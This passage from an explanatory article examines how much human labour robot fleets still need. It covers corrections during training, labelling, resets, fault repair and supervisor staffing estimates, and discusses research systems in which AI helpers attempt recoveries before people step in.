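In the correction stage, operators still took over from robots that were going wrong, but the policy learned only from one-second stretches in which the human made every movement. The researchers also left out the start of each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or move abruptly.

At this stage, people made 58 percent of the movements in the 978 phone-packing attempts that the researchers kept. Across tasks, the share ranged from 40 percent for charging phones to 75 percent for arranging flowers. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, a 58 percent share gives a fan-out of 1.7, so one person could not have kept two such robots busy. The study does not report how many operators took part.

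On stool assembly, success at this stage fell from 80 to 63 percent when the fleet grew from eight robots to 16, perhaps again because the robots got too little human attention. A company may therefore need nearly one operator per robot when it teaches a new task, even if it needs very few a month later.

### Labels, resets and repairs

Collective Experience Learning doesn't use human corrections, but it still needs human labor. During the 96-robot run, operators watched for safety, marked each attempt as a success or failure, and reset the objects. The robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or about 24 a minute. If labeling and resetting took one person 30 seconds per attempt, 12 people would have been busy throughout, or one for every eight robots.

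On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Faults account for only slightly more than one of the other 31, so most were probably waiting for a reset or going through one. The gap between attempts works out at about 1.3 minutes per robot. A remote supervisor could do the labelling but not the resetting, which needs someone in the room.

Faults occurred every 22 minutes on average, counting those that began within two minutes of each other as one. There were 30 separate incidents on 22 robots:

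- Nineteen began with a computer or network problem, and half of these lasted 15 minutes or more.
- Nine began with hardware such as a joint, battery or sensor. The longest took 72 minutes.
- Two involved a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off.

In one case, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when computer memory ran out, and they did not return that day.

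Together, these incidents took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time, because the software restarted each failed robot's program while the others kept working. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have completed 14 percent fewer attempts if every fault had required a five-minute restart of the whole system. But people still had to repair hardware, and a better policy alone won't make faults of this kind rarer. At the same rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have a fault about every two minutes.

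Other researchers are trying to automate the remaining human work. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a vision-language model that judges success in place of a person pressing a key. On three tasks with a real arm, success rose and people gradually intervened less. With another judge that often mistook near-successes for real ones, people still had to intervene often, so poor labels can create more work than they save. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models to organise practice so that nobody has to reset the scene between attempts.

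In normal service, the next customer's order replaces some of these resets, but a failed attempt can still leave a mess that someone has to notice.

### A thousand robots at 98 percent

Robots that succeed 98 percent of the time can still keep a team of supervisors busy. Suppose 1,000 robots each try to pack a phone every four minutes. They make 15,000 attempts an hour and fail 300 times. If every failure leads to a help request that takes two minutes to resolve, ten supervisors would have to work without a pause. With 12 supervisors, the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of 27 seconds.

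The staffing estimate is also very uncertain, because the measured failure rate for phone packing comes from only two failures in 120 trials. That result is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5 and 6 percent, which for the 1,000 robots means between 70 and 880 requests an hour. A company would need thousands of trials under its own working conditions before it could use such a figure to plan staffing.

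A lower failure rate reduces the number of supervisors needed only if the fleet grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. Failures in phone packing fell from about 21 per 100 attempts to fewer than two, a twelvefold drop. A company that then ran twelve times as many robots would get as many requests for help as before.

### AI models that try first

An AI model can also answer a request before a person does. Plus One Robotics decided against this for picking parcels, but several research teams tried it in 2026, mostly to reduce the human work in training.

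*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent between four robot stations and a human operator. The agent first practises in a simulated copy of the workstation, where it can cause failures and work out how to undo them without breaking anything. On the real robots, a vision-language model compares recent camera images with the scene at the start. When something has gone wrong, the model names a remedy, such as pushing down a ring caught on the tip of a peg. A separate recovery policy tries the remedy within a time limit, and the model checks whether the robot can continue. If the robot has not learned a suitable remedy or the attempt fails, the operator demonstrates one, and the recovery policy learns it.

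Across four tasks, training on this experience raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. The skills therefore prevented a little under half of the remaining failures. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5 percent in the first round to zero in the fourth. One round without interventions on one task doesn't establish that people will no longer be needed, and one attempt in eight still failed across the four tasks.

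In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software learns when a robot needs help while the robot is still learning. The software can let the robot's policy continue, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a programmed routine. Each use of help carries a small penalty, and the software regularly makes the policy work unaided to measure how much it has improved. On five tasks with one arm, the robot succeeded in 89.7 percent of attempts, with a human intervention rate of 0.77 percent. When a person made all the corrections, the success rate was 83.7 percent and the intervention rate was 54 percent.

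An intervention rate of 0.77 percent does not mean that one person could have supervised a hundred such arms, because Lin and colleagues kept a human override for safety, which is useful only if somebody is watching. For that person to supervise other robots, the system would also have to recognise reliably when it needs the override.

An AI agent can help a robot learn a task that the agent can't do itself. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a failure detector called an AI agent whenever a robot strayed too far from the demonstrations. The robot learned to insert a USB plug in eight minutes and stopped needing the agent by its 45th attempt. When the agent did the tasks alone, it failed all ten attempts at inserting the plug because it could not locate the socket precisely enough. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts at hanging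 a decorative knot and seven of ten at folding a towel. A company using this agent to answer robots' requests for help should therefore have it handle towel folding but send plug insertion to people.

If an AI helper resolved 44 percent of the phone-packing fleet's 300 hourly requests, about the share Recova's skills rescued, roughly 170 an hour would still reach a person, and those robots would have waited while the AI tried. Unless a robot can wait safely, the software should alert a supervisor immediately rather than after the AI gives up.

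### What is left for the supervisors

As robots and AI helpers learn to deal with common problems, people handle the rest. *UniIntervene* (2026), which describes the predecessor of Lin and colleagues' system, anticipates reserving human supervision for cases that learned recovery can't resolve. The number of requests may then fall much faster than the amount of human work.

Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests an hour. Ninety are easy and take 30 seconds each, and ten are hard and take five minutes each. That is 95 minutes of work, enough to keep two supervisors busy 79 percent of the time. If the robots learn to handle all the easy requests, the number of requests falls by 90 percent, but the work falls only to 50 minutes. One supervisor would have enough time to do it, but by the Erlang C formula a robot would wait 25 minutes on average, because each hard request blocks the queue for five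 minutes.

Supervisors may also fail more often at the cases that remain. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six teleoperators' success rates at packing phones ranged from 25 to 95 percent, even though they did the whole task themselves rather than taking over after a robot's mistake. A supervisor who takes over after both the policy and an AI helper have failed also has to work out what each did to the scene.

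Supervisors get less practice when robots request help less often. With 300 requests an hour and 12 supervisors, a problem that makes up one request in 50 reaches each supervisor about every two hours. If the robots' success rate rose to 99.9 percent and the company kept all 12 supervisors, each would see the same problem about once per 40-hour work week. A smaller team would get more practice but be less able to handle a surge in requests. A company could keep the larger team and have it practise on simulated failures. The two fleet experiments ran for hours at a time, which is too short to measure how quickly supervisors lose their skill.

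Fast learning also makes it easier for one bad update to reach every robot. AGIBOT advertises that new policies arrive within minutes. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues measured a median of 38 seconds for a robot to load a new policy after its release. A robot needs several minutes to make tea, so the whole fleet could be running a faulty policy before the first failed attempt ends.

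Training can make a policy much worse. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that the stool-assembly policy's success rate fell from 63 to 2 percent after it was trained on corrections from a single robot. Even a smaller drop would overwhelm the phone-packing fleet's supervisors. If an update took the 1,000 robots from 98 percent success back to 79, they would send about 3,150 requests an hour instead of 300, enough work for 105 people.

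Trying each update on a few robots first would limit the damage but slow learning, though perhaps only modestly. In the phone-packing test with 16 robots, success was 75.0 percent when the robots got a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7 percent with one every 500, and 80.0 percent with one every 1,500. A company could also keep the previous policy on every robot and switch the fleet back as soon as requests for help start to rise. The supervisors would then have to help only the robots already stuck.
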